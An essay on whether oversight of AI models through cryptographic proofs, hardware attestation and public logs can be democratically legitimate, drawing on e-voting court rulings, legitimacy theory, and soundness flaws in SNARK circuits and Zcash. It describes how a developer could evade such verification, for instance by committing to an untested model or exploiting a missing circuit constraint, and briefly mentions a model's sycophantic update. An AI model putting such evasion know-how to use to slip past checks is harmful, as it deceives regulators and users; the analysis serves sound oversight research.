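# Public legitimacy of oversight that citizens cannot check themselves

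## What cryptographic checks prove and who can run them

Cryptographic oversight uses mathematical evidence to supervise an organisation. The organisation produces evidence that it followed a rule, and outsiders check that evidence on a computer without seeing the secrets behind it. A few election authorities have used such evidence to let voters check a count without revealing anyone's ballot. More recently, researchers have adapted it to artificial intelligence, where developers guard their models as trade secrets and governments want assurance about what those models are. The evidence can be extremely strong, but hardly anyone can judge it without help. Whether a government may rest its authority on such evidence is a question of democratic theory as much as of mathematics.

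Suppose a law requires every large AI model to pass a safety test before the public may use it. A developer's model passes, and the developer opens its service. The model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers set by training, and the developer will not share them because that would give away the product. How can it show that the model now answering the public is the one that passed?

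Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split a safety claim like this into two assertions. The first is that some system passed the test, and the second is that the system people reach under the same name today is that system. A developer can make the second assertion false without meaning to deceive anyone. In April 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, and the company reversed the change within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. The identifiers that developers attach to replies do not resolve this uncertainty. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of the most detailed one available, OpenAI's, across six model names over two months, and it did not identify a stable system for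 any of the six. States would face the same problem with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists, among the building blocks of a possible treaty, a proof that the trained, tested and deployed models are the same.

### Commitments, signatures and proofs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called its hash. Changing one weight among billions produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its weights therefore cannot later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. Cryptographers call this property binding. They often also want a commitment to be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about the contents, so the committer mixes in random data before hashing. Without the random data, anyone could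 find out whether someone had committed to "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and comparing the results with the published hash.

A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. She uses the private key and the text to compute a string, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced that string for that text. In the example, the testing laboratory signs the statement that the model with a certain hash passed a certain test on a certain date. The signature establishes who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but a laboratory that ran the test badly or took a bribe can still produce a valid signature.

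Together these tools let the developer show which weights the laboratory says it tested. They do not prove that the weights matching the hash produced the reply on a user's screen. If the weights were public, users could rerun the model on the same question and compare the replies. If the weights are secret, the developer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

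The usual classroom example has a checker who cannot see the thing in dispute. Peggy has two balls that she says differ in colour. Victor is colour-blind and suspects that they are identical. He holds one in each hand, lets her look, puts both behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Peggy must say whether he swapped. If the balls do differ she is right every time, which illustrates completeness: an honest prover with a true statement passes. If the balls are the same she can only guess, and she survives each round with probability 1/2. After 20 independent rounds a cheat is still standing with probability

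(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576,

or less than one chance in a million. That is soundness, the property that a false statement will almost never pass. The third property, zero knowledge, holds because Victor already knew whether he had swapped. He could have written out the full record of correct answers without Peggy, so the record cannot have taught him which ball is red.

Since Victor could have invented the record, a film of the session should convince nobody else. He and Peggy could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A proof meant for millions of strangers therefore has to work without a live exchange. The common remedy, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, replaces the coin with a hash of what the prover has already written down, so that the prover cannot pick convenient challenges and anyone can recheck the proof years later. However, a cheating prover can now retry as often as it likes, and if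 each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, it needs only about a million attempts. Working systems make the odds much lower. Solberg (2026) calculates a soundness error of 2^−103, roughly one in 10^31, for *Sable*, a system for proving the output of openly published language models, assuming that the hash function behaves like a random one.

Researchers have built prototypes for proving both assertions in the running example. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, produced proofs that a model with private weights had reached a stated score on a public test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, with which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a response came from it. Anthropic, an AI company, and its academic collaborators tested FlashProve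 on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single chip, but it still needs 70 to 95 times the chip time of simply running the model. Both kinds of proof must also refer to the same commitment to show that the model that passed the test is the one that replied.

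Another method, attestation, relies on hardware. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a report of the software it is running. A checker verifies the signature and compares the report with a list of approved software, but has to trust the chip's maker for the rest. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built the running example this way in *Attestable Audits*. A public log links a model's hash to its test result and lets users confirm that a reply came from the model with that hash.

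### Checking an election in three steps

The closest precedent in public life for this sort of evidence is end-to-end verifiable voting. Voters can check that the system recorded their own vote as they intended, and anyone can check the count. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) explains the method for election officials in three steps.

The voter first checks that her vote was cast as intended. The machine encrypts her choice so that only holders of a secret key, not the voter herself, can read it. To test the machine, she may ask for as many encrypted ballots as she likes and cast only one. The authority then decrypts the rest, and she checks whether they contain what she entered. The machine cannot predict which ballot she will cast, so a rigged machine risks getting caught, as Peggy does with two identical balls.

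The next check is whether the vote was recorded as cast. The voter takes home a receipt with data about her encrypted vote and looks for the matching entry on a public list. The receipt does not reveal her choice, so she cannot use it to sell her vote.

The last check is that votes are tallied as recorded. The authority publishes a mathematical proof that the announced result follows from the encrypted votes on the list. One method adds up the votes while they are still encrypted and then proves the total correct. Any member of the public may write or run a program that checks the proof. Ali and Murray (2016), in *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems*, say more cautiously that any "technically-minded person" can do it.

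In the first step, the voter knows what she entered, which no expert does. A user of an AI service has no comparable knowledge. She cannot tell from a competent reply which model should have written it, so every step of her check depends on evidence supplied to her.

### Four abilities behind "anyone can check"

Advocates of these systems often say that anyone can check the evidence. This can mean four different abilities, and the number of people who have each one varies enormously. Nobody seems to have counted these people, so the numbers given here are guesses.

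Running a checking program is relatively easy. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a user downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment and a proof of about 19 megabytes for each request, and that the check takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Most homes have the necessary hardware. Most people in those homes couldn't install research software from a code repository, but tens of millions could, and nearly everyone could run the check if someone packaged the program as an app. Users would learn only that a program they did not write had printed "accept".

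Reading the program's code takes a professional programmer, and spotting a subtle or deliberate flaw takes one with experience of cryptographic software. Probably tens of thousands of people have that experience, and they are free to inspect FlashProve's code because it is public. Benaloh and colleagues note that rival parties, newspapers and interest groups can each write a program to check an election, so a citizen who cannot read code can use one from a source she trusts, or several. If a program reports an error, whoever wrote it must point to evidence specific enough for others to confirm.

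Even fewer people can check the mathematics, perhaps a few thousand specialists in proof systems worldwide. Computers have started to help. FlashProve's developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so readers no longer have to search a long argument for gaps. Someone still has to go through the Lean statements by hand to confirm that the theorems mean what the accompanying paper says they mean. Pogorelec notes that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs) and that the team does not promise that all three agree.

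The rarest skill is telling whether the statement proved is the one that matters. Constantin writes that each reply arrives with a proof that the committed weights produced it, and most readers will come away believing that. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, describes a narrower guarantee. By default, a proof covers only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of following a given stretch of text. Language models commonly choose tokens by a weighted random draw, which FlashProve does not check. If the provider cuts a reply short, it passes as a shorter reply. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. If Solberg is right, a reply can have a valid default proof even when most of its words came from somewhere else.

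Even a proof that covered every word would leave two further gaps. First, these proof systems work in exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model and serve the converted version. When Solberg converted one model with 32 billion parameters, the new version preferred the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. A safety result for the original may therefore not hold for the converted version, which the laboratory would need to test. Second, the weights are only part of the service. Ristea and Mavroudis count the developer's standing instructions to the model, its retrieval tools and its misuse filters as parts of the system under test. If the model passed with a filter in place and the developer later switched the filter off, every proof about the weights would still verify.

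No profession trains people to catch all this. It requires knowing what the test was for, how the service is put together and what the proof asserts, so a regulator would probably have to assemble a team. Mathematical skill does not supply this knowledge. A cryptographer can confirm that a proof is valid without noticing that it proves the wrong statement, and an official who cannot read code may be the one who asks about the filter.

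### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Most people will take the evidence on someone's word, so the difference between trust and trustworthiness matters. Trust is an attitude of relying on someone and expecting not to regret it, while trustworthiness is a fact about whether that party is honest and competent enough to deserve the reliance. Either can exist without the other. For example, a regulator might publish impeccable proofs that nobody believes, or a green tick that everybody believes but nothing supports. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) opens its discussion of election evidence with a phrase from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, "Trustworthiness before trust". That order seems right, because people who trust an untrustworthy party are easier to cheat.

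An institution has normative legitimacy if it has a right to be accepted as an authority, and perceived legitimacy if people do accept it as one. A wholly trustworthy laboratory might have neither. It could hash honestly and test carefully and still have no standing to decide which risks the public should bear.

Bernhard and colleagues hold that for an election outcome to be accepted as legitimate, it should convince everyone, especially the losers, and leave no valid grounds for challenge. The first condition concerns perceived legitimacy and the second normative legitimacy. Elections tend to meet both together because the rules for choosing a winner are settled before the vote, so the loser of a well-evidenced count has little left to dispute. Oversight of AI may not meet both, because a person harmed by a model that passed its test could accept every proof the developer offers and still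 ask who chose the test.

The democratic case for cryptographic oversight is that any citizen could run a checking program, even though most never will, and a developer that knows this cannot count on cheating unnoticed. Benaloh and colleagues favour verifiable elections but warn that verifiability "adds nothing if these capabilities are not exercised". They think a tiny fraction of voters is usually enough, provided the machine cannot predict who will check, and that voters may leave much of the work to people they choose. Bernhard and colleagues also require that someone report a failed check and that the authorities act on it. The checkers' choices matter even more for AI. At 70 times the cost of an ordinary reply, a developer will probably prove only a sample of its replies, and whoever picks the sample has the same role as Victor's coin.

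If the public's theoretical ability to check cannot replace actual checking, someone has to check on the public's behalf. Citizens will then need reasons to accept that checker, and they must be able to weigh those reasons without knowing any cryptography.

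## Deciding what citizens are owed

German constitutional law does not allow the state to make voters depend on experts for assurance that an election was honest. The rule comes from a dispute over the 2005 federal election, in which about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed keys on a panel laid out like the ballot paper, and the machine stored her vote on a removable memory module, with no paper record. At the end of election day, the machine counted the stored votes and gave the totals. Two citizens challenged the election, and the case reached the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009).

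The official assurances about these machines resembled the ones an AI developer might offer. The national metrology institute had tested samples, the interior ministry had approved the type, and the manufacturer had to declare that each machine was identical to the approved sample. A machine could also print two checksums for comparison with that declaration, but the program that computed them was part of the software being checked. The ministry refused to release the test reports or Nedap's technical documents, citing company secrets. One of the complainants therefore asked much the same question as in the running example, which was how anyone outside could tell that the software in the polling stations was the software that had passed the test. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, told the court about tests showing that someone with brief training could swap the memory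 chips in a closely related Dutch model in less than five minutes.

The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The Nedap machines failed that standard whether or not anyone had tampered with them, and the court did not decide whether they were secure. Voters saw only a display confirming that the machine had registered their vote. Polling officials could confirm that the machine had processed as many votes as there were voters, but not that it had credited those votes to the right parties. A recount would have repeated the calculation on the same stored data.

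The main argument for this rule is that parliament gets its authority from the vote, and other offices get theirs through parliament, so a hidden fault in the count affects the authority of them all. The court held that the government's duty to run elections properly is not enough to assure citizens that the count is correct. That seems right, since a government that vouches for the count is vouching for the source of its own power. The court added that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, who therefore have the task of monitoring them, and that under the rule of law citizens must be able to see what state bodies do. It also had a practical reason to be strict about computers. Falsifying paper ballots on a large scale takes considerable effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas a single change to a program can alter the votes on every machine that runs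 it.

The court reasoned that official testing did not make up for the lack of a public check, because only specialists can evaluate a technical examination and the examination takes place long before anyone votes. It thought that publishing the test reports, or even the source code, would contribute little for the same reasons. It also found that seals, criminal penalties and the ability to compare any machine with the tested sample at any time were not enough, even together.

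The developer in the running example wants to prove this same match with a tested sample. A voter wants to know whether the machine counted her vote, and the identity of its software is only indirect evidence of that. If a law requires the served model to be the tested model, proof of identity shows that the developer has complied, but it is still only indirect evidence that the model is safe.

The judgment still allows electronic voting in which a machine prints each vote for the voter to inspect and keeps the paper for a recount, or a scanner counts ballots that voters have marked by hand. The court expressly left open whether other techniques could qualify, so it is unsettled whether Germany could use end-to-end verifiable voting. Voters can test the encryption themselves, but they need a program to check the total, and the court said that voters must not have to rely on a system they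 cannot personally inspect. On a strict reading, an encrypted count would probably also need a paper record.

The court allows exceptions where another constitutional interest requires them. It accepts postal voting, which is harder for the public to monitor, because it lets more people take part. It found no comparable justification for the Nedap machines. Machines that also keep a paper record can prevent accidental miscounts just as well, and they let a voter check the record of her own vote without revealing it to anyone else. Faster counting did not justify the Nedap machines either, because hand counts usually produce a provisional national result within hours. The court did not weigh Nedap's trade secrets, although secrecy is the main reason for using zero-knowledge proofs in AI oversight.

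The court still let the election result stand. It saw no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been manipulated, judged the possible effect on the distribution of seats marginal at most, and gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place. It also noted that the officials had acted while the law was still unclear. This reasoning is awkward because machines that nobody can check are unlikely to leave signs of manipulation. But rerunning part of a 2005 election in 2009 would have been a drastic response to a suspicion without specific evidence. An AI regulator would face a similar choice if it discovered a flaw in a proof system after millions of people had used the model.

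### Legal systems that accept more expert help

In May 2009 Austrian students could vote online for their representatives in the national students' union. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2011) later struck down the ministerial regulation for the online vote, but on narrower grounds than the German court's. Austria's constitution does not hold bodies like the students' union to the electoral principles that apply to parliament, and the court had no constitutional objection to letting students vote online. It found the regulation unlawful under an ordinary statute because the regulation did not specify how, and by what criteria, the election commission could check that the system had worked without error.

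The Austrian court used almost the same formula as the German one but applied it to the election commission, which must be able to check the essential steps reliably without calling in experts. Individual voters must be able to follow the procedure, though the court allowed in its provisional reasoning that they might need expert support to satisfy themselves. The regulation had let commission members and observers read the source code, but the court objected that it did not provide for an examination whose results the interested public could see. The court also held that certification by experts cannot replace the state's own guarantee that the principles of the election have been kept. By then the minister had given up online voting for the students' union, mainly because few Austrians had the required smart cards, according to the Council of Europe's *National report Austria*.

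Other countries leave more to specialists. Estonia has offered online voting in parliamentary elections since 2007. Several Swiss cantons also offer online voting, under federal rules that require the system's operator to publish the code and independent experts to examine the system. In both countries voters can do a simple check on their own vote, but only specialists can judge the evidence about the whole count.

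The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights organisation to which all these countries belong, has written common standards for such systems. Under the first version (Council of Europe, 2004), an independent body appointed by the electoral authorities was to verify the voting system, and the supplier had to disclose the system's components at least to those authorities. *Recommendation CM/Rec(2017)5* (2017) replaced it and contains 49 standards, according to *Updated European Standards for E-voting* (2017). Recommendations do not bind member states. Still, by setting standards for electronic voting instead of advising against it, the governments accepted that systems most voters cannot inspect may have a place in democratic elections.

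The mathematics is the same in Germany, Austria and Estonia, so the disagreement must be about what citizens are entitled to. In Germany they are entitled to check for themselves, while in Austria and Estonia they are entitled to have someone competent check for them under public rules. Choosing between these standards for an unelected body requires a more general account of why people should accept a decision.

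### Citizens' say, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, asks what could give people a moral duty to obey a collective decision they disagree with. He finds two answers in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Government by the people, which Scharpf calls input legitimacy, means that binding decisions originate in the preferences of those they bind, so that people obey themselves when they obey the law. Government for the people, or output legitimacy, means that decisions serve the common interest by dealing with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve. Output legitimacy also includes limits on what a majority may do to a minority, such as constitutional rights and independent courts.

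In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) argued that neither effective problem-solving nor democratic accountability can fully make up for a lack of the other in a national democracy. He also argued that how much justification a policy needs depends on what it puts at risk. A policy that interferes with life, liberty or property needs far more justification than a common standard for electrical plugs does.

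Scharpf's scheme barely covers what happens between citizens' demands and the results. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt borrows the engineering term "throughput" for this middle part. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the procedure, which Schmidt judges by whether it works effectively, whether those who run it answer for what they do, whether the public can see what is going on, and whether it is open to affected groups in a balanced way.

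In the running example, suppose that to pass the required test, a model must refuse 99 of every 100 requests for help making a biological weapon. A model passes, and the developer proves with every reply that it came from that model.

Input legitimacy depends on who chose that test and pass mark. A parliament may have voted for them, or given the decision to an agency it can overrule. Or the developers' trade association may have written the test and a ministry may have copied it into a regulation, and the proofs would be just as valid.

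Output legitimacy depends on whether the rule prevents harm. If each request has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of success, someone who asks 200 times gets help at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

The developer can therefore prove perfect compliance with a rule that hardly slows down a patient attacker. A regulator could learn this by studying attackers and the test, but not by checking proofs.

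A valid proof bears mainly on throughput. It shows that nobody swapped the model between testing and deployment, so the rule, good or bad, was applied as written. Similarly, Schmidt says EU institutions use the quality of their procedures to promise that citizens' input will become policy without being corrupted. A proof cannot give citizens a vote or improve a test, but it has some value for input and output too. Voting for a safety law is futile if developers can secretly evade it, and a good test protects nobody if the public gets a different model from the one tested.

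Even within throughput, a proof covers only part of what Schmidt asks for. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, describe accountability as a sequence in which an organisation provides information, others discuss it, and misconduct may bring sanctions. A proof provides unusually reliable information, but someone still has to question the developer and have the power to fine it or stop the service. The contribution to transparency is mixed, because the public learns only that the developer kept a rule. A proof contributes nothing to inclusiveness. Patients' groups, biosecurity researchers and small developers may want a say in how the test is run, but the proof will pass verification whether or not anyone listened to them.

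Schmidt also thinks that better procedures barely increase the public's sense that a government is legitimate, while corrupt or incompetent ones can discredit everything it has done. One of her examples is the European Commission under Jacques Santer in the 1990s. One commissioner signed a large contract for her personal dentist to do research on HIV, and the resulting scandal overshadowed the Commission's work on the euro and on enlargement. She argues from cases like this and not from measurements of opinion, so the pattern is plausible but not established. If the pattern holds for AI, the public will give a regulator little credit even for a billion valid proofs, but will blame it heavily for one failure it tried to hide.

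Some scholars doubt that throughput is a separate kind of legitimacy. Steffek (2019), in *The limits of proceduralism*, objects that the concept is poorly delimited and lends itself to defending technocratic bodies, because it offers them a standard that suits them. Schmidt and Wood report that he also suspects discontent with the European Union has little to do with procedure. On this view, people are angry about migration, economic stagnation and unfair distribution, and better-run committees will not help. Schmidt and Wood also discuss Parker, who studied the European Commission's attempts at more inclusive policy-making. He argues that forums for this purpose always exclude someone, and that what people can say in them depends on who gets in.

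Schmidt and Wood largely accept the theoretical criticism. They reply that throughput is an "umbrella concept" for several standards that need not go together, and that good procedure complements giving citizens a say and producing good results but cannot replace either. Their reply preserves throughput as a useful checklist, but hardly as an independent source of a right to rule.

The categories also overlap in the running example, where a public consultation on the pass mark could count as citizens' say or as good procedure, but the choice of label makes no practical difference. Steffek's worry about apologetics is more serious. A regulator criticized for a weak test could point to its flawless proofs, and most of its audience could not tell that it had changed the subject. Parker's point also applies, since a consultation on proof systems would mostly attract people who already understand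 them, many of whom work for the supervised companies.

### Whether the election standard binds a regulator

People already accept much oversight that they cannot check. Few patients could evaluate the clinical trials behind a medicine, and few savers could work out whether a bank holds enough capital. If the German standard applied to all public authority, drug and bank supervision would be illegitimate almost everywhere, which is hard to believe.

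Elections also warrant different treatment in principle, because they authorise the people who oversee everything else. If the count is false, citizens have no higher official to turn to. Regulators, however, have elected officials above them. Scharpf points out that independent central banks and agencies rest on legislation that sets their purposes and powers, and that an ordinary majority can reverse their decisions or end their independence. Schmidt describes national agencies as working in the "shadow of politics" for the same reason. A citizen who distrusts the drug regulator can vote for a party that promises to reform it, without knowing any pharmacology.

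What citizens are owed also depends on what is feasible. Paper ballots give elections a method that ordinary people can follow, so a country can demand a lay check and still hold elections. No comparable method exists for medicines, and no one knows how to show a layperson that secret weights produced a particular reply. A government that insisted on lay checking would have to make developers publish their weights or do without the evidence.

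But some of the German court's reasons apply beyond elections. Its argument from the rule of law concerns the exercise of state power in general. Its worry about software applies at least as strongly to AI, because one altered model can affect everyone who uses the service. Scharpf's claim that justification must grow with the stakes also suggests that AI oversight needs strong justification, since few regulators supervise anything that could do as much damage as help with a biological weapon.

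A more troubling difficulty is that political control works only if someone notices when a regulator has failed. A dangerous medicine makes people ill, and their doctors, relatives and lawyers start asking questions. A failed bank closes. Laypeople cannot check the supervision of medicines or banks, but they can eventually see that it went wrong and punish the government responsible. If a developer substitutes a cheaper, less safe model, however, its users may notice nothing. The first visible sign could be a disaster, or there might be no sign at all, in which case nothing would prompt voters to use their power to reform the regulator.

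The comparison with medicines and banks is also weaker because the public there relies on experts who have seen the evidence. Drug reviewers can read the trial data, and bank examiners can read the loan files. Under a zero-knowledge regime, even the regulator's experts may never see the weights. They learn that a particular statement is true, with more certainty than an inspector could get from reading files, but they cannot browse the weights and find a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The public's long acceptance of expert inspection is therefore not direct support for having experts check proofs.

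*Borders of Technocracy*, a dissertation by Fjørtoft (2023), takes a middle position. Fjørtoft argues that the demands on an agency depend on how uncertain its knowledge is and how serious its errors could be, and that no single institution has to meet every requirement of democracy as long as the system as a whole does. On this view, an AI regulator may rely on proofs that citizens cannot read, provided that other institutions meet the democratic requirements that the proofs do not. An AI regulator would need more of this support than a regulator of kitchen scales, because the science of AI safety is unsettled and mistakes could do serious harm.

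The election standard therefore applies to the decisions around the proof, though not to the proof itself. A citizen needs no expert knowledge to find out who chose the test, what a pass means in plain words, who checked the proofs, what happened after a failed check, and which elected body can change the rule. These are the essential steps by which the regulator exercises power over her, and it has no good reason to hide them or bury them in technical documents. The Austrian ruling suggests a further duty. A regulator will need experts, unlike the student election commission, which was supposed to manage without them, but it should not let a private laboratory's certificate replace its own responsibility.

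International oversight is the hardest case. Within a country, citizens can give up direct checking in return for the power to replace the people in charge. Scharpf notes that when the European Court of Justice interprets the EU treaties, governments can reverse its interpretation only by amending the treaties, which requires unanimity and ratification by every national parliament. A treaty body that verified AI models might be just as hard to correct. Voters in one country who thought its safety test inadequate could replace their own government and still be bound by the test, even if the body offered better proofs of its findings.

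## Listing what must still be trusted in a "trustless" system

Some advocates of cryptography think citizens should not have to depend on regulators and laboratories. They aim for "trustless" systems, whose users need not trust the people who run them. The word became popular with Bitcoin and other blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep and check together. Bitcoin appeared after the 2008 financial crisis, when many people had lost faith in banks. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Blockchain as a Confidence Machine* (2020), the premise is that users escape the discretion of central institutions they consider untrustworthy by submitting to a technical system with rules fixed in code.

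A bank can freeze one customer's account and leave another's alone, but a program that checks proofs applies the same test to everyone. Without proofs, users of an AI service depend on the developer's honesty about every reply. Proofs let them depend instead on components that are the same for everybody and that outsiders can mostly examine in advance. If those components work, a developer that is short of chips cannot secretly substitute a cheaper model.

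De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, reply that trust moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. Roughly, they use "confidence" for the expectation that a system will keep working as it should, and "trust" for a decision to depend on someone who could let you down. They argue that cryptography and financial incentives increase confidence in a blockchain, but that this confidence depends on people running and governing the network properly. The general point is hard to dispute, but a regulator also needs to know which people it is trusting, and for what.

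### What a proof about a model relies on

To prove that the tested model produced a certain reply, someone must first specify exactly what the proof should establish. Proof systems cannot work on ordinary programs, so programmers translate the model's calculation into a circuit, a long list of equations that only a correct calculation should satisfy. The developer's proving program combines the secret weights with public inputs (the commitment, the question and the reply) to make a proof, which the user's checking program accepts or rejects. Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters once and must then destroy the secret inputs. All proof systems rest on a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody can solve some mathematical problem in a feasible time. Attestation requires trust in different things, starting with the key inside the chip.

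| What users rely on | Who can inspect it | What a fault looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The statement | Anyone, if the regulator publishes it in plain words, but judging it takes knowledge of the test and the service | Proofs pass, but they establish something other than what people care about |
| Its translation into a circuit | Specialists in circuits, if the code is public | Honest proofs pass as usual, and so do some false ones |
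| The link between the inputs and the real model | The laboratory and the regulator; users can only compare commitments | A valid proof about the wrong model |
| The hardness assumption | Research cryptographers, now with help from AI | Nothing, until someone publishes an attack |
| The setup | Specialists can check the public record, but only the participants know whether they kept a secret | Forged proofs look exactly like honest ones |
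| The proving and checking code | Experienced programmers, if the code is public | A faulty prover makes honest proofs fail; a faulty checker accepts false ones |
| The power to change any of these | Anyone, if the rules and the changes are public | A routine software update |

Most of these faults produce no visible signs. If false proofs start to pass, the only person who knows may be the one who benefits, whereas the developer or its customers will complain if honest proofs start to fail.

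The link to the real model is easy to overlook because the mathematics doesn't cover it. Suppose the user's app takes the commitment from the same message as the proof and never compares it with the one on the laboratory's certificate. The developer can then commit to an untested model and prove, truthfully, that this model wrote the reply, and the app will show a green tick. A laboratory could cause the same problem by testing one file and hashing another. No proof would reveal the mistake, because the proof only concerns the hashed file.

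### Faults in circuits and code

An ordinary program computes an answer. A circuit only excludes wrong answers, and any wrong answer that the programmer forgot to exclude will pass.

For example, suppose a proof must show that the model chose its highest-scoring token. Token A scores 45, token B scores 40, and the developer wants to pass off B as the winner. The circuit asks for a number d, the winner's lead over the other token, such that

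40 = 45 + d.

The programmer assumed that d could not be negative, but circuits use arithmetic that wraps around at a huge prime number p, as a clock wraps around at twelve. In this arithmetic, −5 is the same as p − 5, which is an acceptable value for d, so B passes. The circuit needed another constraint to keep d small and positive, say below 2^32. Ordinary testing will not reveal the omission, because honest proving software always supplies the true lead.

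Faults of this kind are common. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities that auditors and others had reported since 2018 in systems built on SNARKs, a widely used family of short proofs that need no live exchange. Of these, 99 were in circuits, 23 in the implementation or design of the proof system, 13 in the software around it, and 6 in the tools that turn source code into equations. In 124 cases, or 88 per cent, the fault broke soundness, so a cheat could have passed off a false statement as proven. These figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they cover only faults that were found and published, mostly through audits. But they refute the idea that these systems are "just math", which Chaliasos and colleagues set out to challenge.

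Automated tools miss most such faults. In *SoK*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) tried six tools on 70 real faults in circuits written in Circom, a popular language for such circuits. When they isolated the faulty code, at least one tool found the fault in 32 cases (45.7 per cent). On complete projects, which are what an auditor receives, the tools found 11 of the 56 faults that the researchers could still test (19.6 per cent). Even with isolated code, no tool found a fault in a circuit's basic design.

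A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, so programmers don't have to write circuits by hand. Specialists can then concentrate on the machine's own circuits, but a fault there can affect every program that runs on it. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six of these machines and found 11 faults in three of them. One fault, in a system that auditors had already examined, earned a $50,000 reward. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 more in production systems, and the maintainers have confirmed and patched them all. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines another threat, the compiler that translates source code into machine instructions. If the compiler makes a mistake, the machine can produce a valid proof about a program that differs from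 the one the programmer intended.

### Two counterfeiting flaws in Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency whose users can hide the details of a payment while using a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is legitimate. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the company that created Zcash, noticed an error in a cryptography paper that the currency relied on while he was preparing a conference talk. An attacker could have used the error to create unlimited counterfeit coins without anyone noticing, as Hackett (2019) reported in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*.

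The fault lay in the procedure for generating the public parameters, which also produced extra values that should never have been available. According to OSV's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), an entry in a public vulnerability database, a cheat could use these values to get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another. Gabizon (2019) explained in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that one genuine proof was enough to forge a proof for any other public input. The flaw would have remained even if all the participants in the setup had destroyed their secrets. In the running example, a developer could have converted one honest proof about the tested model into proofs for replies that a cheaper model wrote.

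Academic review had missed this kind of error before. Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, reported a flaw in a related proof system after papers at several leading conferences had built on the system.

At first only four people, all Zcash insiders, knew about Gabizon's discovery. On 28 October 2018 they included a fix in a planned upgrade without telling the people who installed it. They warned two other affected projects in November and told the public on 5 February 2019. The secrecy was defensible, since an early announcement would have helped attackers. But for eight months, users of a currency worth over $1 billion when Gabizon found the flaw had to trust four people not to exploit it. The company saw no sign that anyone had, but admitted it could not be certain.

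The second flaw was in the circuit for Orchard, a pool of hidden coins that Zcash opened in May 2022 with a different proof system. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Hornby, a security researcher, found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) traces the flaw to a missing constraint. In one step of a calculation, the circuit didn't check that the value supplied by the person making the proof was the one the step was supposed to use. A cheat could therefore have spent the same coin repeatedly, with a proof that passed each time.

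The flaw had existed for four years, and the proofs would have hidden any counterfeiting because they reveal nothing about payments. Zcash limited the possible damage with a simple safeguard outside the proofs: it counts the coins that enter and leave each pool and does not let more leave than came in. This protected the total supply, but the count could not show whether some of the coins still in the Orchard pool were fake.

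Wilcox and colleagues thought earlier exploitation unlikely, partly because the flaw had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers for years. That is a reasonable argument about attackers, but it also shows that years of expert scrutiny guarantee little. They added that users should not rely on "our assessment, or anyone else's", and proposed moving the coins into a new pool and counting them as they left the old one, so that anyone could verify the supply. The proposal shows the appeal of a trustless system, but until such an upgrade was in place, users had only an expert assessment to rely on.

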